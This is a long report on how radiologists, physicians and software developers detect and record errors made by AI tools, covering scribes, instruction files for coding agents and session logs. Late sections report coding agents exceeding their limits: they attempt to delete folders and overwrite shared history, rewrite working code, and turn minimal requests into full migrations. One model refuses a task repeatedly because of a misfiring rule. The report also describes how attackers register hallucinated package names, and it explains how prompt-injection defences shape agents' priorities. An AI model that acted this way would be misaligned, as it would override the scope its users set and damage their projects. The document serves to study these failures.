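Keeping the AI's results on record could also make radiologists more likely to defer to it. In the experiment, they went along with more false alarms when they thought the results would stay in the patient's file. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when anyone can later see its results. Allegheny County's screeners felt a similar pressure when they thought the county was watching their overrides. But if a hospital deletes the AI's results to keep its radiologists independent, it loses the evidence it needs to find the tool's errors.

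A sensible compromise might be to store the AI's results apart from the patient's file and use them to assess the tool, not individual radiologists. Software could automatically compare the results with radiologists' reports, as some national registries do on a larger scale. Radiologists would then have to write something only when they could add a reason, such as "marked the end of a rib". It is uncertain whether such records could be kept out of legal cases.

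### Teaching files of AI errors

Radiology departments have long kept teaching files, collections of instructive cases for trainees. Hodder, a medical student writing for the American College of Radiology, proposes that hospitals add libraries of AI misreadings. In one of her examples, an AI flags surgical scarring as an infection, and the radiologist recognises the scarring from the patient's history and earlier scans. In another, residents review a set of scans that the hospital's AI has flagged for bleeding around the brain and explain why they agree or disagree with it.

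The proposed library fits the problem in Brisbane, where knowledge of the tool was lost when the staff who had it left. It would also help trainees, who rely on the tools more than their seniors do and have seen fewer of their mistakes. Radiologists are used to learning from collected cases, and a picture of a false alarm shows a newcomer what to look for better than a general warning that the tool "overcalls". But Hodder's examples are hypothetical, and the proposal includes no test of whether such a library would make anyone better at catching errors.

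The choice of cases would matter a great deal. Radiologists will most easily remember and contribute striking false alarms, such as the circled feces. Trainees who studied a library of those would learn that the tool often makes absurd mistakes, which they will soon find out anyway, and they might be encouraged to dismiss correct marks, as the mammography readers did. A better library would mix false alarms with correct marks that radiologists had wrongly rejected and cancers that both the tool and the radiologist had missed. Hospitals can collect such cases only if they follow patients to a final diagnosis.

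Each case should also list the software's name and version and roughly how often the error occurs. After an update, someone would have to run the old images through the new version and remove from the library any errors it no longer makes. Otherwise the library would repeat the problem Lebovitz saw among the breast radiologists, who had kept their low opinion of their tool through several versions.

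## Physicians and the errors of AI note-taking tools

AI scribes are tools that draft notes of medical consultations. Physicians who use them can often recognise an error at once because they have just taken part in the conversation, whereas a radiologist may wait years to find out whether a dismissed mark was cancer. Most physicians correct the note and move on to the next patient without telling anyone.

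An AI note-taking tool records the consultation, converts the speech to text and uses a language model to turn the text into a draft note. At the University of California, Irvine, a draft can have four sections: the history of the patient's illness, the physical exam, test results, and the assessment and plan, where the physician gives a diagnosis and next steps. The physician chooses which sections to put in the patient's record, edits them and signs the note.

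Hospitals expect physicians to edit these drafts, so correcting one is technically within official procedure. But it has the same effect as other workarounds, because the physician gets an accurate note while the tool's defect remains. Similarly, when the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study borrowed linen from another unit, they got what they needed but didn't fix the cause of the shortage.

Physicians have good reasons to put up with correcting AI notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where documentation time fell by about 30% per visit in a first evaluation, and where doctors made more eye contact with patients once they no longer had to type. It also cites an American study in which self-reported burnout dropped within 30 days. Newer evidence from primary care suggests smaller savings, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026).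 *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that patients in one medical group were about as satisfied as before, and that providers considered the tool safe as long as they checked every note. The cardiology clinic had reason to check its notes too, because its scribe once turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care.

### How physicians edit and adapt

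*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 clinicians at Irvine, most of whom had used an AI scribe in more than 50 visits. The clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or included talk about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room. Several complained that the tool left out their uncertainty. When one called a diagnosis possible, the draft would present it as definite.

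Some clinicians had changed how they talked during the visit, for example by saying aloud which arm a rash was on when the patient pointed at it. One narrated a rectal exam step by step, and another went through the plan for each problem at the end of the appointment. Others used only the sections of the draft they trusted. These are clearer workarounds than editing, because the clinicians had learned what the tool tends to leave out and acted in advance. But Guo and colleagues warn that medical jargon spoken for the tool may confuse the patient. Clinicians also said that training was generic, so they had to learn by trial and error.

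The same group compared drafts with finished notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They classified 713 changed passages in 200 notes that two vendors' tools had drafted and 73 clinicians had edited. About 40% of the passages involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses, with some overlap. In one example, a clinician changed the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 milligrams.

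A vendor can see such edits without anyone filing a report, because it can compare the draft with the final note. At the University of California, Davis, the vendor calculated the share of words physicians had changed. The median was 9%, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The share of words changed is a poor measure of error, because correcting a dangerous dose may take one word, while a physician who likes bullet points may rewrite a whole paragraph that had nothing wrong with it. Guo and colleagues read the edits but did not check whether the draft or the clinician was right.

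### The University of California comments

Comments from users are more informative because a physician who writes one usually explains what went wrong. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied the comments that physicians at a large American hospital system wrote about an AI scribe made by Abridge. Two of the researchers had previously proposed pooling individual users' reports to evaluate AI systems.

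Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used the tool in 50,123 outpatient visits. The app let them comment on any note, and they wrote 467 comments, fewer than one for every 100 visits. All of the comments came from 55 physicians, one of whom wrote 151.

Dai and colleagues used a language model to represent each comment as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for comments with similar meanings. A program then grouped the comments whose numbers were close together. Some groups had little to do with safety. One consisted of 22 comments praising the tool for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome", and another consisted of the single word "comprehensive", repeated. The program also left 148 comments ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems.

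The researchers therefore removed 77 comments that were mostly praise or fragments and ran the program again on the remaining 390. This separated the types of error more clearly:

| Group | Comments | Share | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drugs, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone numbers for sleep centers |
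| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns, awkward language |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing risks and benefits of surgery, missing diagnoses |
| Misattribution | 37 | 9.5% | Statements credited to the wrong person, wrong past diagnoses |
| Formatting and organization | 34 | 8.7% | Exam findings or plans in the wrong section |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing or disorganized information |
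| History, assessment and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, problems that nobody had discussed |

Dai and colleagues call all 390 comments safety-related, which is a broad use of the term. About a quarter were classed as wording or formatting problems, and a missing phone number is usually less serious than a wrong dose. The medication errors are the most worrying, and a physician can usually recognise them without waiting for a test result.

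The second-largest group seems to exist mainly because one sleep specialist wrote many comments, so it isn't evidence that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. An equally bad record in cardiology would go unnoticed if no cardiologist wrote comments.

The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping at most ten comments from each physician. The limit affected only five people, but it left just 101 comments. If both totals come from the same data, those five had written nearly nine-tenths of the 390. The sleep group still had 13 comments, so at least three came from someone other than the specialist. That is slightly better evidence of a real problem than 67 comments that might all have come from one person.

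The hospital system also surveyed users of several vendors' scribes and received 428 free-text responses from 279 physicians. Only 50 of the physicians used Abridge, but the answers were similar across vendors. Some physicians said the scribes reduced typos, let them pay more attention to the patient, and produced notes that needed little editing. Others reported wrong immunization records, invented diagnoses and exam findings, and so much editing that it added to their work. The survey reached far more physicians than the comment box did, but it collected general impressions, which are harder to trace to a particular note.

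### Why the comments cannot give an error rate

Suppose that each of the 390 comments described a real safety problem in a different note. The share of problems that physicians reported would then depend on how many there were. The error rates below are invented for illustration:

| Notes with a safety-relevant error | Number of such notes | Share reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 501 | 78% |
| 5% | 2,506 | 16% |
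| 10% | 5,012 | 8% |

The same set of comments could therefore come from a fairly reliable tool whose users report most of its errors, or from a tool ten times worse whose users rarely report them. The count also leaves out every error that the physician did not notice.

Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. If the sleep specialist had worked somewhere else, the total might have been a sixth lower with the same software. If physicians got tired of commenting, the tool would appear to improve. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that physicians may correct errors without reporting them, and they treat the comments as evidence that problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. Even a few comments are useful for that purpose, and hospital staff who have read 72 complaints about medications know what to check next.

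### Asking physicians to rate their drafts

Estimating an error rate requires examining notes whether or not anyone complained about them. Taylor and colleagues did this at Davis in the summer of 2024 with 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe. The physicians rated 356 of their 7,545 draft notes on a short form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

Accidental omissions appeared in 18.0% of the drafts and invented information in 11.5%, while 9.3% included something from the visit that did not belong in the note or that the tool had attributed to the wrong person. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. Most problems were minor, but 19 drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had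 not recommended. Another wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes.

If serious errors were equally common in the visits that Dai and colleagues studied, about 2,700 notes would have had one, and 390 comments would equal roughly 15% of that number. If problems of any severity were counted, the figure would be closer to 2%. These are rough estimates because the hospitals and dates differ, but they suggest that physicians leave most errors unreported.

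The Davis figures may be too low, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, and by then they might have forgotten something the draft left out. Most also rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, and as volunteers they may have been unusually keen on the technology.

### Comparing tools on the same consultations

In a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Ashok Reddy and colleagues avoided relying on memory by giving 11 AI scribe tools and 18 human note-takers recordings of the same five primary care visits. RT Magazine reports that the humans included physicians, pharmacists and nurses, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI notes scored lower on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. The gap was especially large for a patient with back pain. The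 Hospitalist reports that the humans averaged 43.8 out of 50 on that case and the AI tools averaged 20.3.

The study compared people's notes with unedited AI drafts, so it does not show that a physician who uses a scribe will sign a worse note. Its scores also measure general quality, on which raters can disagree widely. An audit of three commercial scribes, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), cites earlier research in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely correlated. Fox and colleagues also mention a vendor's study that found invented information in 20% of notes written by physicians, compared with 31% of AI notes.

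Fox and colleagues, who build evaluation software commercially, ran 142 mock or scripted consultations through the three scribes and got 565 notes. They had AI models search for possible errors and then had two models try to refute each important one. At least one error remained after this check in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates in many hospitals. Excluding name and date errors, the figure was 24.8%.

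Many of the errors occurred under conditions that a physician could learn to recognise:

- **Telephone consultations.** Two scribes wrote up what patients said as though the physician had examined them.
- **Inaudible names.** One scribe called a patient "Gemzar", which is a brand of chemotherapy drug.
- **Future plans.** An electrocardiogram that the patient still had to arrange appeared in the note as already done.
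- **Changes of mind.** A clinician mentioned a thumb splint and immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two scribes recorded the splint.

The last example comes from a single consultation, but clinicians at Irvine had similarly found that a draft might keep the first version of a patient's story unless somebody explicitly restated the correction. A physician who knows these patterns can read the exam section especially carefully after every phone call.

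Other errors were specific to one product. Only one of the three scribes regularly left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated, and it did so in both of its note formats. A physician who switched to another scribe would have to learn the new one's weaknesses and might waste time checking for an error that it seldom makes.

The audit also shows how much an error rate depends on the reviewer's standard. In a sample of 115 notes, Fox and colleagues had one of their AI models apply a more lenient standard, keeping any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with an error rose from 28% under the original procedure to 97%. Two physicians who checked some of the results agreed with 32 of the 33 errors that the models had confirmed. But they also thought that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were genuine, so the original standard was probably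 too strict. A published error rate for a scribe means little without an explanation of what counted as an error.

### Ontario's approved scribes

Health authorities can test scribes before physicians start using them. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals evaluate the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the evaluations of the 20 vendors that the agency approved, and found errors in the notes from every one:

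- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to show how often a tool makes such errors. But 17 products left out details on the same subject, which suggests a systematic error that physicians could watch for whichever scribe they use.

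The evaluators noticed the errors, but these had little influence on the outcome. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still win approval. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the Auditor General points out that they could have processed the recordings several times.

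Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred during testing, not in medical appointments. That is true, but the test was meant to predict how the tools would perform in appointments, and the province approved them anyway. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, some Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that the headlines missed the main problem, and that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified claims mattered more than the invented details.

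More than 5,000 physicians had joined the program and nobody had reported any harm to a patient, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Like Boeing's claim that the 787's autothrottle had caused no problems in service, the lack of reported harm doesn't account for any errors that users caught in time. Official guidelines told physicians to review the notes, but the province did not require them to confirm in the software that they had. The Auditor General recommended that vendors add a confirmation step. This would at least remind physicians to check, though a busy one could click the button without reading the note.

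### Errors that physicians miss

Little is known about how many errors get past physicians. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training young doctors to use scribes, notes that hospitals rely on physicians to catch mistakes, but published studies have not shown that physicians are good at this review or that they do it.

The most direct evidence comes from a different task, replying to patient messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, with errors planted in four of the replies. For each error, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to Epocrates.

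Physicians may be better at checking notes of their own consultations, because they remember what the patient told them, but they may still miss omissions. A doctor who dictates a note has chosen the words and can recognise a wrong one. As the review *For the record* points out, an AI scribe also has to select what is clinically relevant, which takes judgment. If the scribe leaves out the patient's shortness of breath, nothing in a fluent paragraph shows that it is missing.

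At Davis, physicians left unchanged 14.9% of the 960 drafts for which the vendor supplied figures. This figure is weak evidence of the real temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, though a commentary in Medical Economics (2026) connects the two. The physicians found no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they rated, so a careful reader could easily leave 15% unchanged. To find out whether physicians had stopped reading, the hospital would have to look for errors in the unedited notes.

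*AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026), written by two radiologists, describes how an AI scribe's error can spread after a physician signs the note. A later medication list may repeat a wrong dose, a referral letter may summarise it, and a billing department or another AI tool may treat it as fact. If the note omits a symptom, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it. Hospitals already have this problem with text that doctors copy from one note to the next. Sorin and Klang have no data on how often scribe errors spread this way, and they want researchers to follow signed notes to find out.

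The next doctor is also less able to notice the error. The physician who signed the note took part in the conversation, but a colleague who reads about a physical exam six months later has no reason to suspect that the consultation was by phone. Some clinicians at Irvine want scribes to read the patient's existing record, which would prevent many wrong names and missing details. But the tool could then also copy an old error into a new draft, where the error would match the rest of the record.

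## Software developers and their written rules for coding agents

Like physicians who correct an AI scribe's notes, software developers can expect their AI tools to repeat the same mistakes. But developers can write their corrections down where the tool will read them.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and tests, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

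The model behind a coding agent does not learn from its sessions with developers. If a developer tells the agent on Monday to stop using a certain library, the agent can follow that correction until the session ends, because it is part of the conversation. A new session on Tuesday starts without it. Some agents can save notes between sessions, but developers usually rely on an instruction file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that they keep with the project's code.

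The agent's software inserts this file into the conversation before the developer's request. Claude Code adds an introduction stating that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior" (Xu and Wu, 2026, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*). Colleagues share the file along with the code, so a rule that one developer adds after a bad session reaches everyone's agent.

### Rules that answer a mistake

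Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, logged 118 failures by the AI agents that helped run a personal archive of job applications, language study and deadlines. The log covers about six weeks and pairs each failure with its fix. For example:

- An agent quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed. The new rule was to check the newest entry first.
- Agents estimated several hours for mechanical jobs that took minutes. The new rule set one to five minutes as the normal estimate.
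- An agent put an em-dash in a cover letter although a written rule already forbade it. This time the fix was a small program that rejects any letter containing one.

Rules like these contain workaround knowledge, since they record an error that a coding agent tends to make and a way to prevent it. Adding a rule is not strictly a workaround, though, because the makers of coding agents encourage developers to write instruction files.

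Many other rules only describe the project, giving information a new human colleague would also need, such as where the passwords are or how to name a constant. It can be hard to tell from the wording whether a rule was written in response to a mistake. A developer might write "do not modify unrelated files" after an agent changed files it shouldn't have, or might copy the rule from a template.

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers about how they create their rules. About 48% said they add rules when the AI makes mistakes, but 72% have an AI generate rules and then refine them, and 38% adapt rules from other projects or templates. Developers also rarely write down why they added a rule. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions in 1,867 public projects, and only 0.9% included the reason for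 adding them. An outsider therefore usually can't tell whether any agent ever made the mistake a rule guards against.

### What developers put in the files

Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 32,564 public software projects and found configuration for AI coding tools in 2,923 of them (about 9%). Developers can configure these tools in eight ways, but instruction files were by far the most common and often the only one in use. Of the 1,305 projects with files for Claude Code, 95% had an instruction file and only 3% had hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points in the agent's work. A hook can block an action even if the model ignores a written rule against it.

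In *Beyond the Prompt*, Jiang and Nam (2026) studied the rules in 401 projects that used Cursor, an AI code editor. They classified the rules of 30 projects line by line and had a language model apply their scheme to the rest. They identified five themes: information about the project, conventions such as code style, guidelines, examples, and directives about how the model itself should behave. Only the directives have no real counterpart in documentation for people.

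Knowledge of an agent's errors can appear under the other themes too. One project's description includes the line "No need for 'postcss-import' or 'autoprefixer' anymore". A model trained on many older projects might otherwise add these two add-ons. Jiang and Nam suggest that such lines help agents avoid outdated features, and point out that the information is usually not obvious from the code.

Few instruction files deal with security. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) found that security and performance each came up in only 14.5% of files. Only 4% of the 7,310 rules that Cai and colleagues collected from 83 projects concerned security.

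Agents may still often make security mistakes. Cai and colleagues think that rule files reflect what causes frequent, visible trouble during daily work. A file in the wrong folder annoys the developer at once, but an insecure database query works normally until somebody attacks it. Similarly, radiologists see every false alarm their software raises but few of its misses.

Cai and colleagues' survey and their analysis of actual rule changes differ sharply on how often developers write rules in response to errors. In the survey, 78% named correcting the AI's errors as a main reason for changing their rules. But when the researchers examined 1,540 changes, they could identify a clear reason for 511, and only 32 of those (6%) were corrections.

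The researchers attribute the gap to negativity bias, because an agent's mistakes are more memorable than routine additions. That may be part of the reason, but the two figures also measure different things. A developer who corrects one error for every 15 routine additions could truthfully tick the survey's box and still have a correction rate of about 6%. The researchers also had to infer the reasons for changes from commit messages (the notes developers attach to saved changes) and from which other files changed at the same time. They might not have recognised a correction if a developer added a rule in irritation and labelled the change "update rules", so the true share could be well above 6%.

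Many errors never lead to a written rule. Of the 118 failures in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log, 23 led to a new or edited rule and 38 to a fix in code. In the other 57 cases, the author only corrected the affected document. The log also omits minor mistakes that the author corrected in conversation with the agent. The author had a policy of recording every repeatable failure, so ordinary developers probably leave far more out of their files.

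### Do the rules help?

Thousands of instruction files are public, which makes them an unusually accessible record of what users believe about a tool. How useful they are to an outsider depends on whether those beliefs are right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 679 rule files and ran Claude Code more than 5,000 times. The tasks came from a set of 500 real bug reports, and the agent solved one if its repair passed the project's tests. The researchers first ran every task three times without rules. They kept 58 that the agent had solved once or twice, because rules could make little difference to tasks that it always or never solved. They then tried different rule files on those 58:

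| Rules in the agent's file | Tasks solved (of 58) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50.0% |
| Expert-written | 37 | 63.8% |
| Random files from GitHub | 37 | 63.8% |
| Popular files | 35 | 60.3% |
| Popular files with the sentences shuffled | 33 | 56.9% |
| Files for the right kind of programming | 33 | 56.9% |
| Files for the wrong kind of programming | 34 | 58.6% |
| Files already in Claude Code's format | 33 | 56.9% |

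Random rules helped by 13.8 percentage points, as much as the experts' rules did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any sensible-looking instructions make the model more careful, so their presence matters more than their content.

The evidence that rules helped at all is weaker than the table suggests. None of the seven rule files beat the no-rules run by a statistically significant margin. The researchers rely on all seven doing better, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same no-rules run, so an unlucky result in that run would make every rule file look good. A second experiment on 58 such tasks gives reason to suspect this happened. The agent averaged 60.3% over three runs without rules, and the expert and random files beat that figure by only 3.5 points.

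The researchers also tested a set of 18 expert rules on 35 tasks, removing one rule at a time. Removing any of three rules made results noticeably worse, and all were prohibitions: don't refactor (reorganise) unrelated code, don't install new dependencies, and don't modify unrelated files. Removing any of four others, all positive advice such as following the existing code style, improved results. Removing any of the remaining 11 made little difference.

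The effects were mostly tiny, although it makes sense that a capable model has more use for limits than for advice to write good code. Without the rule about dependencies, the agent solved three fewer tasks out of 35, and without the one about unrelated files, it solved two fewer. When the researchers tested each rule on its own, the ban on new dependencies was among the worst, since the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it had previously solved. Only the rule against refactoring had a sizeable effect, of seven tasks, and even that would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

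These results are a reason to distrust developers' theories of why their agents err. Suppose an agent fails a task half the time, at random. After one failure, the developer decides that the agent didn't read the tests carefully and adds a rule about it, and the agent succeeds on the next try. The developer will credit the rule, but the agent had a 50% chance of succeeding anyway, and a random rule might have done just as well.

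*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reports that after developers added rules against their agents' mistakes, none of those mistakes recurred in 11 working sessions. That is encouraging, but an error that occurs in one session out of ten has a 31% chance of not appearing in 11 sessions even without a rule.

Developers can correctly report an error even when they are wrong about its cause. For example, a developer might notice that an agent rewrites code nobody asked it to touch, and write a rule against it. The observation is useful to an evaluator even if the rule does nothing, but the developer's explanation and the rule both need testing.

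### Success rates and obedience

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found less benefit from instruction files than Zhang and colleagues did. They tested four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. AI-generated files lowered the success rate slightly and raised costs by at least 20%.

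The two studies agree more closely than their headline results suggest. Zhang and colleagues' gain of 13.8 percentage points amounts to eight more tasks solved out of 58 selected for being borderline. They report that rules made no difference to tasks the agent always or never solved, so the gain across all 500 tasks is 1.6 points. That is close to the 2.4 points that Gloaguen and colleagues found for developers' files, and the true effect could be zero in both cases.

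The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost. But descriptions of how the project was organised did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

Both studies counted a task as solved if the code passed its tests, which often don't cover a team's conventions. For example, if a project stores money in whole cents, its agent needs to do the same, and a random rule from the internet won't include that convention. Zhang and colleagues left project-specific rules out of their expert set, although these made up 65% of the rules they collected. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that instruction files are useful for specifying non-standard practices.

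Cai and colleagues measured how well projects complied with 160 rules before and after developers added or changed them. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Some of the increase may be the developers' own work, since they often tidy up existing code when they add a rule.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested fixes on the mistakes that had prompted them, restoring the archive to its earlier state and repeating the task three times with the fix and three times without. The written rule about time estimates made no difference to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with or without it. An automatic check worked better. A newer model, Sonnet 5.5, left outdated totals in the documentation in all three runs without the check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed with the check.

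Another rule required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was close. This spoilt part of the experiment because the computer's clock was ahead of the restored files, which made old deadlines look imminent. As a result, Sonnet 5.5 refused the time-estimation task all six times.

Automatic checks can also count near misses. Over about three and a half weeks, the author's hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the project's shared history. A block doesn't always mean a near miss, because the hook also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

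### Rules that nobody deletes

Developers add rules much more readily than they remove them. Chakrabarti found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended up with 39. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions were lost when somebody rewrote most of the file at once, after which the file started growing again. Apart from those rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it.

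This probably describes the files that people keep updating. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects in which developers never changed 74% of their AI configuration files after creating them.

Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why a rule is there. In this model, developers delete a rule only if they can still recover the reason for it and the rule turns out to be unnecessary. The chance of recovering the reason halves about every three commits (saved changes), so developers would never individually delete about three-quarters of the rules, however long the project lasts. Chakrabarti didn't measure the forgetting directly, but inferred it from the pattern of deletions, which fitted this explanation better than the alternatives, such as fragile rules being deleted early.

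Testing rules one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because two rules may prevent the same error. Removing either one then does no harm, but removing both brings the error back. A complete test of 39 rules would cover about 550 billion combinations. Recording the reason for each rule in a comment takes much less work. In Chakrabarti's simulation, AI maintainers who could not leave comments built files about three times the necessary size, while those who could built files only 1.4% too large. The agents met 44% of the hidden requirements in both cases.

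It is unclear how much harm a long file does. Zhang and colleagues saw no decline in success with up to 50 rules. But *TellOnce* (2026) found that agents that look up only the rules relevant to a task retrieved 93% of those rules from a collection of 47 and 80% from a collection of 497.

Some rules remain in use after the model whose mistakes prompted them has been replaced. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi removed the rule about checking the newest log entry, Sonnet 5.5 still checked it in all three runs. The rule may now be unnecessary, but an error that occurs in one run out of five would be absent from three runs about half the time. The original mistakes also involved other models, so the improvement may not come from an upgrade. Of the 511 rule changes that Cai and colleagues could explain, only nine deleted obsolete or redundant rules.

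Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends that developers note which model made a rule necessary and set a date to retest the rule. The 30 test runs on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Radiologists' only comparable way to find out whether an update has fixed a familiar false alarm is to run old images through the new version.

Zhang and colleagues expect advice on how to code to become redundant as models improve. They expect prohibitions to last longer because these express an organisation's priorities, which a model can't know from its training. This is plausible, but their experiments used only one model.

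Outdated rules can also cause new errors. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and the existing code used another, as happens when a team changes its code and forgets to update the file. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex changed working code to fit the outdated file, and after 17 of those rewrites the project failed tests it had passed before.

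Xu and Wu think this is a side effect of protection against prompt injection. Developers train language models to give instructions priority over text the models find while working, so that commands planted in that text don't take effect. A coding agent receives the instruction file as instructions but finds the code while working, so it would give the file priority.

Adding one sentence that gave the code precedence when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4% to 91%. However, the file was the outdated source in all of these projects. A team that writes a rule to move away from an old convention would want its agents to follow the file instead, and this sentence might lead them to keep copying the old code.

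### Package names that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of ready-made code they install from public registries where almost anyone can publish. Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can publish harmful code under it and wait for someone to install it.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models recommend software packages that do not exist, using 16 models and 576,000 samples of generated code. On average, at least 5% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for models with downloadable weights. The researchers also took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time and 39% never did. All of these models are now old,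 so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents make the mistake.

Because the error repeats, it is partly systematic. A developer who knows about it can check an unfamiliar package name before installing anything, but an attacker can also predict which names are worth registering. A developer who doesn't know about it can be misled, because the installation fails with a harmless error message while the name is unregistered and succeeds once an attacker has registered it.

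An experienced developer can add a rule against installing packages without approval, which protects that project as long as the agent follows it. The rule doesn't protect a beginner elsewhere whose agent recommends the same wrong package name. For that, somebody has to report the name to the model's maker or to the registry, which could block it for everyone.

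## Software developers and the corrections recorded in session logs

Instruction files contain only some of what developers learn about their coding agents. Few developers record the rest by hand, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did, but software can record it automatically. A session log contains what a developer and a coding agent wrote to each other, and often the commands the agent ran. If a developer types "I told you not to touch that file", the complaint stays in the log beside the mistake, even if the developer never turns it into a rule.

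Some developers publish these logs with their code. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public projects and searched them for pushback, meaning instances where a developer visibly corrected or rejected what an agent did.

### Finding the corrections

The sessions came from two tools that save conversations with coding agents. SpecStory supplied 14,789 sessions, dating back to September 2024, and Entire supplied 5,785 from the first four months of 2026. In about 12,200 of the sessions, developers used an agent inside a code editor such as Cursor. In the rest, they used one from the command line, most often Claude Code.

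A language model, GPT-5.4, read the logs in three steps:

1. It read each session as a whole and listed the episodes in which a developer had corrected the agent or objected to something, with quotations as evidence. This produced 29,896 episodes.
2. It went through the list again and rejected every episode that the quotations did not support. This left 16,118.
3. It labeled each remaining episode with the form of the error, the probable cause, the cost and how the episode ended.

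The second step removed almost half the list. In many of the rejected episodes, the model had flagged something the developer never complained about. In others, it had flagged an agent for skipping work that the agent might have done outside the recorded conversation. Other searches that use a language model to find errors in logs are likely to produce a similar share of false alarms.

Two people checked 200 of the surviving episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The labels were less reliable. GPT-5.4's labels matched those of the human experts in 84% of a sample for the form of the error, 72% for the cause and 64% for the severity of the damage.

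### Seven forms of error

An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Form of error | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | 38.33% | A developer asked for a minimal change to one database column, and the agent turned it into a full migration |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | A developer asked for pagination, and the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly |
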